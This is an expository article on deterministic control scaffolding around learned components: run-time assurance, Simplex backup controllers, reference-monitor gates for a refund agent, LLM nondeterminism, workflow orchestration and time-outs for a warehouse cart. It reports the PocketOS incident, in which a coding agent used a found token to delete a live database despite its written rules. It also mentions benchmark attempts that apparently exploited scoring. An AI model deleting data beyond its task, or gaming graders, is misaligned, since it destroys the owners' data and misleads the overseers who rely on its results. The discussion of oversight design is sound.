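# Deterministic schedulers, priority queues and hard limits around learned components

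## What is fixed in code and what is learned

Many machines and software services now contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of hand-written rules. Examples include a neural network that steers a vehicle and a language model that answers customers. A learned component's outputs vary, sometimes between two runs on what looks like the same question, and nobody can verify them in full. Engineers therefore seldom let it act alone. They surround it with conventional code, called the control scaffolding, which controls when the component runs, whose work goes first and which actions are allowed.

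The scaffolding is normally deterministic, meaning that for the same inputs and starting state it takes the same steps in the same order and gives the same output. Deterministic code can still be wrong, but an engineer can work out in advance what it will do and reconstruct afterwards what it did. The most important parts of the scaffolding are hard limits, which are rules that code or hardware enforces and that the learned component cannot override. For example, a program that discards a language model's requests to delete records enforces a hard limit, whereas a line in the model's instructions forbidding deletion does not, because the model can still produce the request.

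### Two running examples

The first example is an invented warehouse cart. Its top speed is 2 m/s and it brakes at 2 m/s², so it needs one second and one metre to stop from full speed (v²/2a = 4/4). The learned planner is a neural network that proposes a path and a speed every 40 ms. A control task turns the current plan into motor commands every 10 ms. The safety monitor is code that runs every 5 ms, checks the machine's state and decides whether the planner may keep control. At top speed the cart rolls 8 cm between two plans and 1 cm between two checks.

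The second, also invented, is a refund agent, a language model connected to a shop's systems. It can read orders, issue refunds and delete records. The model itself only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request to run a function, and ordinary code then runs the function or rejects the request. The harm from a mistake depends on the function. Reading the wrong order changes nothing in the shop's records, the shop may be able to recover a mistaken refund, and a deleted record may be lost permanently.

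### One cycle

The cart's cycle starts when a hardware timer ticks. The scheduler, the code that shares out processor time, then starts whichever tasks are due. Input code copies the sensor readings into one timestamped snapshot of position, speed and distance to the nearest obstacle. On every eighth tick of the 5 ms clock, the planner also receives the snapshot and runs its network on it, which is called inference. The plan has a deadline, the latest time it is still useful. The control task takes the newest plan and computes a motor command.

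The check runs next. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on this kind of protection, defines it as a function of the machine's state, x, and the desired input, u_des, which comes from the primary controller (here the planner and the control task together). The function returns the actual input, u_act, which is the only input that reaches the motors. It has to keep the machine within its safety constraints and, as far as that permits, keep u_act close to u_des. The two are usually equal. When they differ, u_act may come from a simpler, better verified backup controller, which on the cart just brakes. The cycle ends with a log entry that records the snapshot, the plan, the command and the outcome of the check, each with its time.

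The check has to look ahead. Suppose a cart is moving towards a shelf at 2 m/s and is 80 cm away. It has not hit anything yet, but it will, because it needs a metre to stop. It has left the recoverable region, the set of states from which the backup controller can still bring the machine to safety.

The function does not depend on how the primary controller works inside. Hobbs and colleagues see this as a large practical gain, because the check gets no harder to verify as the controller grows more complex, and nobody has to verify it again when the controller is updated. The controller can even be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 during a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft's automatic ground-collision system levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In the same tutorial, Hobbs and colleagues caution that the guarantee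 holds for a mathematical model of the machine and lapses when the real machine differs enough from that model. The cart's one-metre figure, for example, would no longer hold on a wet floor. They also do not offer the check as a substitute for having some confidence in the primary controller.

The refund agent has no such clock. A customer's message joins a queue, and the orchestrator, which selects the next step, takes it up in turn. The orchestrator here is code, though in some systems it is another model. Code gathers the message and the order record, and the model then produces a reply or a tool call. A gate, like the cart's check, allows or refuses each tool call before it runs. The log then records what happened.

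Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, give a general form for software, s⁻ → B → G → s⁺. The process starts from an accepted state s⁻ and enters a region B, where the model may call tools, take detours and differ from run to run. G is a fixed exit check, and only a result that passes it becomes the next accepted state s⁺. Before the run, the builder fixes what G will test and records the prompt, model version, inference settings and permissions. Afterwards, a run record keeps the starting state, the path, the outcome of the check and the new state. Their main example is software development, where a proposed change can stay in a working copy until the check is finished. A deletion can't be held back this way, and Mandl and colleagues note that an effect nobody can reverse or compensate for may need to be controlled before it happens. For this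 reason, the refund agent's gate checks every tool call before it runs.

### Why the output varies

Sampling is the first reason the refund agent's behaviour varies. A language model computes a score z for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next and turns the scores into probabilities in proportion to exp(z/T). The serving software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. A high temperature, T, flattens the probabilities, and a low one concentrates them on the highest-scoring tokens. At zero, by convention, the software takes the top token. A builder who leaves T unset may have no way of knowing its value. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) reports 200 calls to each of six commercial systems on 1 September 2026, and lists the default settings as unknown because the providers' interfaces do not disclose them.

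Setting a language model's temperature to zero does not guarantee identical output for identical requests, although in principle it should. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) describes a test in which a large open model, Qwen3-235B, received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

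This happens because of rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits for each number, so the order of a sum matters: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Researchers disagree about what changes the order. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to the scheduling of parallel threads on the graphics processor (GPU). Thinking Machines Lab considers that explanation incomplete, because the same matrix multiplication, run a thousand times on a GPU, gives identical bits every time. The lab attributes the change to batch size. A server groups requests that arrive together, and the size of the group affects how the processor splits up each sum, so one customer's answer depends very slightly on how many other people are using the service at that moment. When the lab swapped in routines that add in the same order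 whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers in its test were identical, which would be unlikely if thread scheduling were the main cause.

A rounding error in the last digits can change a sentence only where two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show a case where "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another run on the same question. The two texts differed from that word on. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), a study of token probabilities across several GPUs and batch sizes, similarly found that the variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. If decisions behave like tokens, which is a guess, a clear-cut refund request will nearly always get the same treatment, but a borderline one may not.

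Small differences can grow more over long outputs. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models in twelve set-ups (two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes), always choosing the most likely token. In a common 16-bit number format, one model that writes out long reasoning had an accuracy on competition mathematics problems that varied across the set-ups with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. In 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation was zero. For the two models without long reasoning, it stayed under 2 points in the 16-bit format.

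A builder can make results repeatable, but the model then runs more slowly. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, 1,000 requests to a smaller model took 42 seconds with the fixed-order routines and 26 without them, though the lab had not tried hard to optimise the routines. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that results from these routines still depend on the GPU architecture, and proposes a stricter form of arithmetic to make the bits match across architectures.

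None of this helps a builder who rents a model that the provider then changes. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with language models, lists batching, silent model updates and replaced GPU routines as reasons why commercial services do not guarantee identical outputs. Its modest precautions are to run both methods in a comparison on the same day, pin a model version where the provider offers one, and repeat the experiment on a model with downloadable weights.

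The cart avoids nearly all of this. Its planner runs on its own processor, one snapshot at a time, with no sampling and no provider, so the same snapshot should give the same plan. But snapshots rarely repeat. The light changes, or a supplier switches to shiny packaging, and the network receives inputs unlike those in its training data. Language models have a similar problem with irrelevant text, which is common in customers' emails. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models sixty graduate economics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage lowered the chance of a correct answer by 12.3 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it.

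### Repeatable, on time, correct

People who want a learned component to be "deterministic" may mean that it should give the same output for the same input, finish by its deadline, or be right. A component can have any one of these properties without the others.

Suppose the cart's planner has frozen weights and responds well within its 40 ms. For one snapshot, with an obstacle 25 cm ahead, it outputs 1.5 m/s every time. The highest speed from which the cart can stop in 25 cm is √(2 × 2 × 0.25) = 1 m/s; from 1.5 m/s it needs 56 cm. The planner is repeatable and on time, but its output is wrong on every run, and repeating the test would only produce the same number.

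Akimitsu's experiment found the same pattern in real models. Each model answered each version of each problem five times at temperature zero, and a consistency score of 1 meant it gave the same final answer all five times. On the versions that asked for an explanation, the irrelevant passage cut accuracy from 0.622 to 0.491, while consistency barely moved, from 0.878 to 0.869. Over all versions, the five models with no reasoning mode dropped from 0.443 to 0.304 in accuracy, but their answers became, if anything, slightly more stable, because they repeated the same wrong answer. This is a single-author preprint in which another language model did the grading (a second grading model agreed on 97.6% of a sample), so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Grading error of that size is still far too small to explain the gap between stability and accuracy.

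Conversely, variation can be harmless. Mandl and colleagues count two results as equivalent when they agree on the properties that later steps use. Two runs of the refund agent are equivalent in this sense if they refund the same amount on the same order, even if they word the apology differently. Repeatability is still useful, mainly for replaying a fault from the log. As for time, a plan may be right for its snapshot, but if it arrives 60 ms later, the cart at full speed has already moved 12 cm.

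*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives an example that shows how the scaffolding can handle lateness and error separately. It pairs a hypothetical fast sorting program that cannot be verified with bubble sort, which is slower but has been verified. The fast program can only rearrange the list, so it cannot add, drop or alter items. A timer detects whether it is late, and a single pass through its output detects whether the list is out of order. In either case, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The result is always correctly sorted, even if the fast program behaves differently each time it runs, and Sha notes that a human could take the fast program's place.

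Sorting is an easy case, though, because checking the answer is much easier than finding it. A single pass through a refund request doesn't show whether the customer deserves the money. Sha notes that with machines, too, it may be impossible to tell whether a command is correct. He proposes a weaker test, which accepts a command if the simple controller can still cope with the state it leads to. Most hard limits are of this weaker kind, so they stop the cart from hitting the shelf but may let it take the wrong aisle.

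### Origins

Engineers distrusted complicated components long before neural networks. A safety interlock blocks an action until some condition holds. For example, the door switch of a microwave oven prevents it from running until the door is closed. Interlocks, circuit breakers and anti-lock brakes all intervene when a system leaves its normal range.

In computer security, the idea came from concern about a malicious user who has legitimate access to a shared computer and can run any program on it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, answered this problem with the reference monitor, which validates every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that user may do. Anderson required that the monitor be tamper-proof, that the system always invoke it, and that it be small enough to analyze and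 test completely. Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, which made it too large to meet the last requirement, and most of it ran with memory checks suspended. The gate on a software agent descends from this design, with the model in place of the untrusted program. APPA, a recent system in Mandl and colleagues' survey, still calls its gate a reference monitor. It checks each tool call before it runs and each result before it reaches the model.

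The backup controller came from control engineering. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) addresses factories whose managers refused software improvements because the last change had stopped the production line. The standard protection at the time was to run identical software on several computers and take a majority vote, which made upgrades nearly pointless. A new version installed on a minority of the computers would be outvoted, and one installed on a majority could outvote the old version even when a bug made it wrong. The Simplex architecture instead runs a new module beside a different, trusted one, which takes over if the new module misbehaves. Its scheduling theory guarantees that tasks meet their deadlines as long as the processor load stays under a calculable bound. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation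 from Sha's group, dates the general statement of the idea to Sha's 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" and describes it as a way of combining two algorithms to keep the safety of one and gain the features of the other.

Sha cites the Boeing 777, which by then was already flying with something close to this design. Its normal flight controller is new and elaborate, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years when he wrote. He says the aircraft should stay within the range of flight that the old laws can stabilise while the normal controller is flying it.

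## Deciding which decisions to leave to the model

For a refund agent, answering one customer's email involves about ten decisions, and the builder has to choose whether code, the model or a person makes each one. The agent has no single boundary like the Boeing 777's flight envelope.

### Three questions for each decision

The builder first lists every decision between the arrival of a request and the end of the job. People tend to leave out the dull ones, such as which message to open next or when to give up, and the model usually ends up making any decision missing from the list. The builder asks of each decision whether a rule can make it from known state, whether anyone can undo its effect, and how soon the system needs it.

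Code should make a decision when a written rule can always settle it using facts that code can look up beforehand, such as a delivery date or the price paid. A model can at best match the rule and will sometimes get it wrong. Mandl and colleagues make this the first of their design guidelines, and use a model at run time only for work that benefits from interpretation, planning or code generation. They add that a model can help at the design stage by writing a program that, once validated, runs without the model.

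Rules can easily check some decisions that they cannot make, and how much freedom the model gets then depends on whether the effect is reversible. Mandl and colleagues present a grid based on how easy a result is to check and whether its effect is reversible. If a result is reversible and easy to check, the model can work freely and code can accept the result automatically. If it is reversible but hard to check, the shop can accept it and review a sample later. If it is irreversible but easy to check, it needs a strict check beforehand. If it is irreversible and hard to check, either a human approves it or the shop uses no model at that point. The grid comes from reasoning about software development, and nobody has yet tested whether following it improves a real process.

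Timing determines which of these protections are possible. A person who takes one second to react would let the cart roll two metres before braking, so code has to do the stopping. A refund can wait until tomorrow, so a colleague has time to review it.

The table applies the questions to the refund agent. The 30-day return period, the $50 threshold and the times are invented, like the shop.

| Decision | Can a rule decide it? | Can the shop undo it? | Needed within | Who decides |
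|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which message to take next | Yes, from arrival time and deadline | Yes | Seconds | Code |
| Which order the customer means | Only if the message gives an order number | Yes; looking up an order changes nothing | Seconds | Model; code checks that the order is this customer's |
| What the customer wants | No | Yes, until something acts on it | Seconds | Model |
| Whether the order is within 30 days | Yes, from the delivery date | Yes | Seconds | Code |
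| Whether a photo shows damage | No | Yes, until the money goes out | Hours | Model; a person reviews a sample |
| How much to refund | Yes, price paid minus earlier refunds | Sometimes | Minutes | Code |
| Whether to pay | Yes, up to $50 | Sometimes | One day | Code up to $50, a person above it |
| How to word the reply | No | No, once it has gone out | Minutes | Model; code checks any amount or date in it |
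| Whether to delete a record | Only in part | Perhaps not | Days | A person; the model may only propose it |
| When to hand over to a person | Partly, for instance after two failed checks | Yes | Seconds | Code, or the model at any time |

The model handles the parts that involve reading and writing. It would probably calculate the refund amount correctly nearly every time, but subtraction in code is always correct and takes almost no compute.

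The photo is the hardest entry to assign because no rule can judge it and a wrong judgement pays out money. The $50 threshold caps the loss on each claim. If the shop pays 1,000 such claims a month automatically and the model misjudges 2% of them, the shop loses at most 20 × $50 = $1,000, which it can compare with the wages of someone who looks at 1,000 photos. The error rate may soon rise, though, because a customer who discovers which photos the model wrongly accepts can send more of them. The shop therefore also needs a limit on refunds per customer.

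### What clean tests can prove

A builder whose model has handled 500 test refunds without a mistake might ask why the model should not decide the payments too. Whether it should depends on how much those tests prove.

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np = ln 20, or about 3. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, there would have been less than a 5% chance of n clean trials, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the rate. For the 500 refunds the bound is 0.6%, so the tests are compatible with up to six mistakes per 1,000.

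To show a failure rate below one in 1,000 requests, the builder needs about 3,000 requests without a failure. A shop with 300 requests a day collects those in ten days if someone checks every outcome. If one request fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n for n requests, so the builder needs about 4,700, which is still manageable.

The same formula works for hours of operation. Civil aviation commonly aims for less than one failure in a billion hours for faults that could destroy an aircraft. Showing this by testing would take about three billion hours without a failure, which is 342,000 years for one machine running day and night, or 342 years for a thousand machines.

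Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot establish failure rates this low in any practical amount of time. They also ruled out running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure probabilities as a way around the problem. The multiplication is valid only if the programs fail independently, and measuring how often they fail together would take as long as testing a single program to the same level.

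Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar result by considering how confident an observer should be in a program. Someone who starts with no strong opinion about a program and then sees it run for t hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failure. Ten thousand failure-free hours therefore justify little confidence about the next million. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, including good engineering practice and models of the system's structure, and found that combining the sources justifies more confidence, but not enough to validate ultrahigh dependability.

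Both papers are about conventional software, so they give no special reason to distrust learned components, but they do give a reason to put the most demanding requirements on something small. The rule that a refund may not exceed the price paid minus earlier refunds takes one subtraction and one comparison. An engineer can read it, prove it correct and test its boundary cases, much as Anderson demanded of the reference monitor, but nobody can do this for a language model. With the rule and the $50 threshold in code, the model's failure rate only has to be low enough for a business to tolerate, and a few thousand tests can show that. The cart's safety monitor is harder to verify because it depends on sensors and brakes that wear out, and if people's lives depend on it, tests alone cannot show that it is reliable enough.

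The 3/n bound also depends on assumptions that are hard to meet with learned components. The trials must resemble the cases in service, but a test set of old emails contains none from customers trying to fool this particular model. The component must stay the same, so n goes back to zero when a provider updates the model. Someone must also notice every failure, which is difficult with refunds because customers who receive money by mistake seldom complain.

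### A rule in words: the PocketOS deletion

Many teams write their limits into the model's instructions but leave its permissions wide. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car-rental businesses, lost its live database this way on 24 April 2026 (date from Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*). The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the cloud company Railway hosted the database.

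The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in the staging environment, where developers try out changes, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held live customer data. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups that the company could see. Car-rental offices opened on Saturday morning with no record of who was coming to collect a car.

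The agent had written rules. When Crane asked it for an explanation, its output included an instruction never to run destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user asked for them. (Git is the tool developers use to track versions of their code.) Crane says this is consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and his own project rules. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the wording did not cover it, although any colleague would have understood the intention. The output also included the statement that the agent had guessed the volume belonged only to staging. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of the cause, because a model asked for reasons after the event generates plausible text rather than a log of what led to the action.

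The token's permissions did not match the rule. Crane had created it to manage internet domain names, but it could also delete volumes. He blames Railway, whose tokens he says cannot be restricted by operation, environment or resource. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token had the widest access available but says that narrower ones existed, down to a single project and environment. He concedes that the process of creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. Both men have a commercial interest in where the blame falls. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes restrict where a program may act. Apart from a separate scheme for outside applications, he mentions none that restrict what it may do there, so a token limited to the live environment might still have been able to delete the live data.

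Railway's web dashboard already delayed every volume deletion by 48 hours, but the API that the agent called deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API, so the mistake can now be reversed without changing the model. Crane's statement mentions only a three-month-old backup, but Abdelwahab later reported a full recovery, which SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) attributes to disaster backups on separate storage.

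Applying the three questions would have kept this decision away from the agent. A simple rule could have settled whether a job in staging may delete live data, nobody could undo the deletion through that interface, and nothing about it was urgent. One incident doesn't show how often agents disregard their instructions, and the same instructions may well have prevented other damage. But a token without permission to delete would have made the deletion impossible, which instructions could not do.

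### Code or model in charge of the workflow

The refund table allocates single decisions, but it doesn't specify whether code takes the agent through a fixed sequence of steps or the model picks each step based on the situation. Researchers disagree sharply about which approach to use.

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-as-Code* that code should control the workflow. In most agent frameworks, they write, the model runs the loop, choosing the next tool and deciding when the work is finished. Their example is a job that fetches eight web pages, summarises each and writes a report. A model running this job may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early. A three-line loop in a program visits all eight every time and calls the model only to write the summaries.

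They reason that a model samples each choice of next step from a probability distribution. A better prompt or a stronger model makes wrong choices rarer but can't rule them out, and the errors accumulate. If a job needs 50 such choices and each is independently right 99% of the time, all 50 are right in only 61% of runs (0.99⁵⁰). At 99.9%, the figure is 95%. Rules such as "run this check before that write" can fail in the same way when they exist only in the prompt. Qi and colleagues also argue that a model choosing the steps must reread the whole history each time to work out where it is, while a program can give it only the part that the current step needs.

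The claim about guarantees is correct, but the loop guarantees only that there will be eight summaries, not that they will be accurate. The compounding calculation also treats every wrong choice as final, though an agent that skips a page can sometimes notice and go back. As evidence, Qi and colleagues report that their own agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 86.8% of tasks within 15 steps on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer work. On the public leaderboard, the same model completed 72.1% with up to 100 steps. The two agents may differ in other ways besides what runs the loop, so the gap cannot be attributed to that alone. Qi and colleagues also accept that a model may be the better controller for open-ended work such as brainstorming, and limit their claim to tasks with a known structure.

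*In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) challenges the use of orchestration for tasks with a known structure. The study used three customer-service procedures written as flowcharts: travel booking and Zoom support, with 14 steps each, and insurance claims, with 55. In one condition, LangGraph, a popular framework, took the model through the flowchart, showing it one step's instructions at a time. In the other, the model received the whole flowchart in its prompt and worked through it on its own. Each condition used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ran 200 simulated conversations per procedure.

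The model did better without the framework. A judge scored each conversation out of 5 for completing the task, and a score of 3 or less counted as a failure. With LangGraph, 24% of travel, 9% of Zoom and 17% of insurance conversations failed, compared with 11.5%, 0.5% and 5% with the flowchart in the prompt. One LangGraph conversation repeated the same question three times before offering any travel options. Putting the whole flowchart in every prompt made a conversation 1.3 to 1.4 times as expensive. Dennis and colleagues conclude that frameworks may have been necessary for earlier models, but that models have improved enough to make them unnecessary for this kind of work.

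The same model played the customer and served as the first judge, so its judgments may have been biased. When GPT-4.1 judged all the conversations again, 11 of the 15 comparisons still significantly favoured the prompt and none favoured the framework, although the prompt's advantage in naturalness almost disappeared. A larger problem is that LangGraph called the model again at each branch to ask which way to go, instead of deciding in code. The choices that Qi and colleagues object to were therefore still sampled, and the model now had only part of the procedure in its instructions. The experiment shows that cutting a conversation into small pieces harms it, but it does not test branches that code can calculate, such as whether an order is less than 30 days old. Even the best result, one failure in 200 conversations, has a 95% upper bound of about 2.4% on the failure rate, which is far too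 high for a rule about deleting records.

Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *StateM* and try to combine the two positions. StateM is a program that runs alongside a coding agent and keeps a runbook, a file that divides the job into a few broad phases such as planning, implementation, review and repair. The agent works as it likes within a phase but must request a move to another. StateM confirms that the runbook allows the move, runs the current phase's exit checks and saves progress before it records the new phase and loads its instructions. If a required check fails, the agent stays in the current phase and can see why. Some checks are commands that the host computer runs, such as a test suite. Others only require the agent to tick off a list, and Qin and colleagues warn against treating a completed list as proof.

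GPT-5.5 with StateM scored 92.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with five attempts at each. The published score without StateM is 83.1%. One task required the agent to set up a web server that updates when someone submits new code. Without StateM, the agent could configure each part but failed all five attempts because it did not reliably check that the whole chain worked. It succeeded in all five attempts when StateM included a phase that it could not leave until it had tried the chain from end to end.

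GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, scored 95.3% with the same runbook, compared with a published 84.9%. Reviewers flagged nine successful attempts as possible exploitation of the scoring, and Qin and colleagues agree that four of them should not count. The score is 94.4% without those four and 93.3% without all nine. The comparison scores came from public results, not fresh runs under matched conditions. Qin and colleagues also refined the runbook on this same benchmark, and report that it came to include at least one grader convention missing from the task description. The gain therefore comes from the phases and the accumulated advice together, and part of it may not extend to other work.

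A second benchmark, BusinessBench, suggests that much of it does not. It groups office-type tasks into families. Qin and colleagues wrote a runbook for each of six families and froze it before testing it on held-back tasks. On those tasks, the average rose by 0.55 points with families weighted equally and by 1.34 points with tasks weighted equally. Across all tasks, budget approvals improved by 12.2 points, while code restructuring lost 2.8 and shop inventory lost 3.7. Qin and colleagues attribute the losses to checks in the wrong places. Each task was run only once per condition, so some of the smaller gains and losses may be due to chance.

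These results complicate the prediction that fixed workflows become obsolete as models improve. The benefit of the unchanged runbook grew from 9.0 points with GPT-5.5 to 10.4 points with GPT-5.6 Sol. But when Qin and colleagues moved it to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from another company, the score fell from 82.7% to 82.0%, and it reached 88.1% only after they spent $37 adapting the runbook. A workflow can apparently keep working with a better model from the same family but fail with a model from another family, so a builder who changes supplier should expect to test it again.

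Supporters of fixed workflows often promise reproducibility as well. Dhage (2026) measured it in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, and Mandl and colleagues cite the result as a sign that builders can test the effect of such controls. Dhage had two small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-27B, calculate expected losses on twelve loans and classify ten contract clauses, each a four-step job. The fixed workflow allowed one tool per step, checked each output and limited retries. The table gives the share of 100 runs whose complete record exactly matched the most common one.

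| Job and model | No fixed workflow | Fixed workflow | Fixed workflow with plan check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan losses, Qwen | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Contract clauses, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Loan losses, Gemma | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Contract clauses, Gemma | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

The fixed workflow alone clearly helped in one case, made two worse and had no significant effect in the fourth. Dhage traced these results to the plan that each model wrote before starting. A step might be named "load_document" in one run and "Load Document" in another, and the strict comparison counted them as different although the tools, steps and results agreed. Dhage then made the model write its plan in a fixed format and rejected any plan that did not fit the workflow. Exact matches rose to between 98% and 100% (the abstract gives 100% throughout, but the detailed results contradict this).

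Much of that improvement comes from how it was measured. Once a plan passes the check, the record stores a standard version instead of the model's own wording, so differences in wording no longer appear. The jobs also left little room for improvement, since the models completed at least 97% of them correctly without the workflow. Wording does not affect response time, which the full workflow cut by 14% to 25% for Qwen and lengthened by 41% to 47% for Gemma, compared with no workflow.

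A builder who wants consistent refunds may do better to focus on the values in each tool call. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compared repeated runs on 19 tasks and found that agents mostly call the same tools in the same order but fill in different values. Dhage quotes average scores of 0.87 for how similar the order was and 0.69 for how well the values agreed. Fixing the order of steps therefore constrains the part that was already fairly stable. In the refund agent, the model can keep the whole procedure in its prompt and handle the conversation in whatever order suits the customer, as long as code calculates the amount and checks the customer's order, the date and the $50 threshold before any money moves.

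## Setting update rates, deadlines and time-outs

The refund agent can take a minute over an email without harming anyone, but the cart moves 2 cm every 10 ms whether or not its planner has finished. A neural network often takes longer to run than the machine it steers can wait for its next action. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) describes a two-armed robot that needed an action every 20 ms from a model that took 76 ms to run, plus 10 to 20 ms for the network connection. The builder therefore has to decide how often each part runs, how old a result may be when it is used, and what the machine does when a result is late.

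### A fast loop around a slow model

The cart's planner, control task and safety monitor are nested loops with periods of 40, 10 and 5 ms, and the fast ones never wait for the slow one. The planner writes each finished plan into a buffer that holds only one, overwriting the previous plan, and the control task reads whichever plan is there. Black and colleagues built their software the same way. Every 20 ms, their controller calls a short function that takes the latest observation and returns the next action, while inference runs in the background. A lock prevents the controller from reading a partly overwritten plan.

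A buffer that kept every snapshot would be worse. If the cart added 200 snapshots a second to a queue and the planner took the oldest 25, after one second the planner would be working on a snapshot almost 0.9 s old, and the lag would keep growing. *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (Teper, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes similar queues in ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software, where each receiving function works through a queue of fixed size, oldest message first. Setting the queue size to one keeps only the newest message.

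Each plan also carries a timestamp, which should be the time of its snapshot. If the cart's planner normally takes 30 ms, a plan is 30 ms old when it arrives and 70 ms old when the next one replaces it. Stamping plans on arrival would make them all look 30 ms younger and would hide a fault that delayed messages by half a second. If the planner and the monitor run on separate computers, their clocks must be synchronized.

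Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive the same range for reaction time in *FASTER*. An event just before a snapshot affects the machine after one inference time, while an event just after it must first wait for the next snapshot. For events at random moments, the planner's reaction time is spread evenly between 30 and 70 ms, with a mean of 50 ms.

### Average and worst-case latency

Engineers built most inference software for data centres, where the cost depends on how many requests a processor handles per second. Grouping requests raises that number but makes some wait for others. Someone reading a chatbot's answer hardly notices an occasional slow reply, so the average response time is a reasonable target there, but a control loop has to work with the slowest reply too.

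Agouzoul (2026), in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, timed a small robot model 100 times on one graphics card. The mean was 405.2 ms and the 95th percentile 407.5 ms. The delay varied little, but every run used the same observation, and Agouzoul warns that in service the delay varies with GPU scheduling, the network and the input. The connection can affect the delay more than the model does. For another model, Agouzoul quotes estimates ranging from 3.2 ms on a data-centre GPU with no network to 273.4 ms over 4G and a slow cloud service.

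Even an accurate 95th percentile is of little use for the cart, because at 25 plans a second, more than one plan a second would, on average, take longer. The builder would prefer a worst-case execution time, which is an upper bound on how long the code can take. An engineer can sometimes calculate this for small, fixed code. *Ensuring Deterministic Timing in a Federated GNSS Correction Pipeline with Lingua Franca* (2026) uses message sizes, line speed and reading intervals to derive a maximum latency of 35.4 ms for software that handles satellite-positioning corrections, and reports that latency stayed bounded over 317 measured cycles. The cart's monitor is simple enough for this sort of analysis. For a large network on a GPU, the builder usually has only measurements, and a later run may be slower than any measured so far. The cart therefore limits the age of the plan, which works however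 long inference takes.

### Choosing the cart's time-out

Suppose the monitor rejects any plan more than 100 ms old. In the worst case, an obstacle that only the planner can recognise appears just after a snapshot, and the planner then hangs. The cart follows the old plan for 100 ms, the monitor takes up to 5 ms to detect that the plan is too old, and the brakes take 50 ms to engage. At 2 m/s, the cart travels 2 × 0.155 = 0.31 m before it begins to slow, and then needs another metre to stop. If the monitor's own distance reading shows the obstacle, the age of the plan doesn't matter, and the cart begins to slow after 55 ms, during which it travels 0.11 m.

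Every 10 ms taken off the time-out shortens the stopping distance by 2 cm, but the planner sometimes overruns, and a short time-out then stops the cart with nothing in its way. Snapshots are 40 ms apart, so when a new plan arrives, the snapshot behind the old plan is 40 ms old plus the inference time. The time-out must be at least that long.

The table shows the effect for invented inference times that exceed 40 ms once in 1,000 runs, 60 ms once in 10,000, 80 ms once in 100,000 and 120 ms once in a million. The planner runs 90,000 times an hour.

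| Time-out | Time until the cart slows | Distance by then | Longest inference tolerated | Needless stops per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ms | 115 ms | 0.23 m | Less than the normal 30 ms | The cart cannot run |
| 80 ms | 135 ms | 0.27 m | 40 ms | 90 |
| 100 ms | 155 ms | 0.31 m | 60 ms | 9 |
| 120 ms | 175 ms | 0.35 m | 80 ms | 0.9 |
| 160 ms | 215 ms | 0.43 m | 120 ms | 0.09 |

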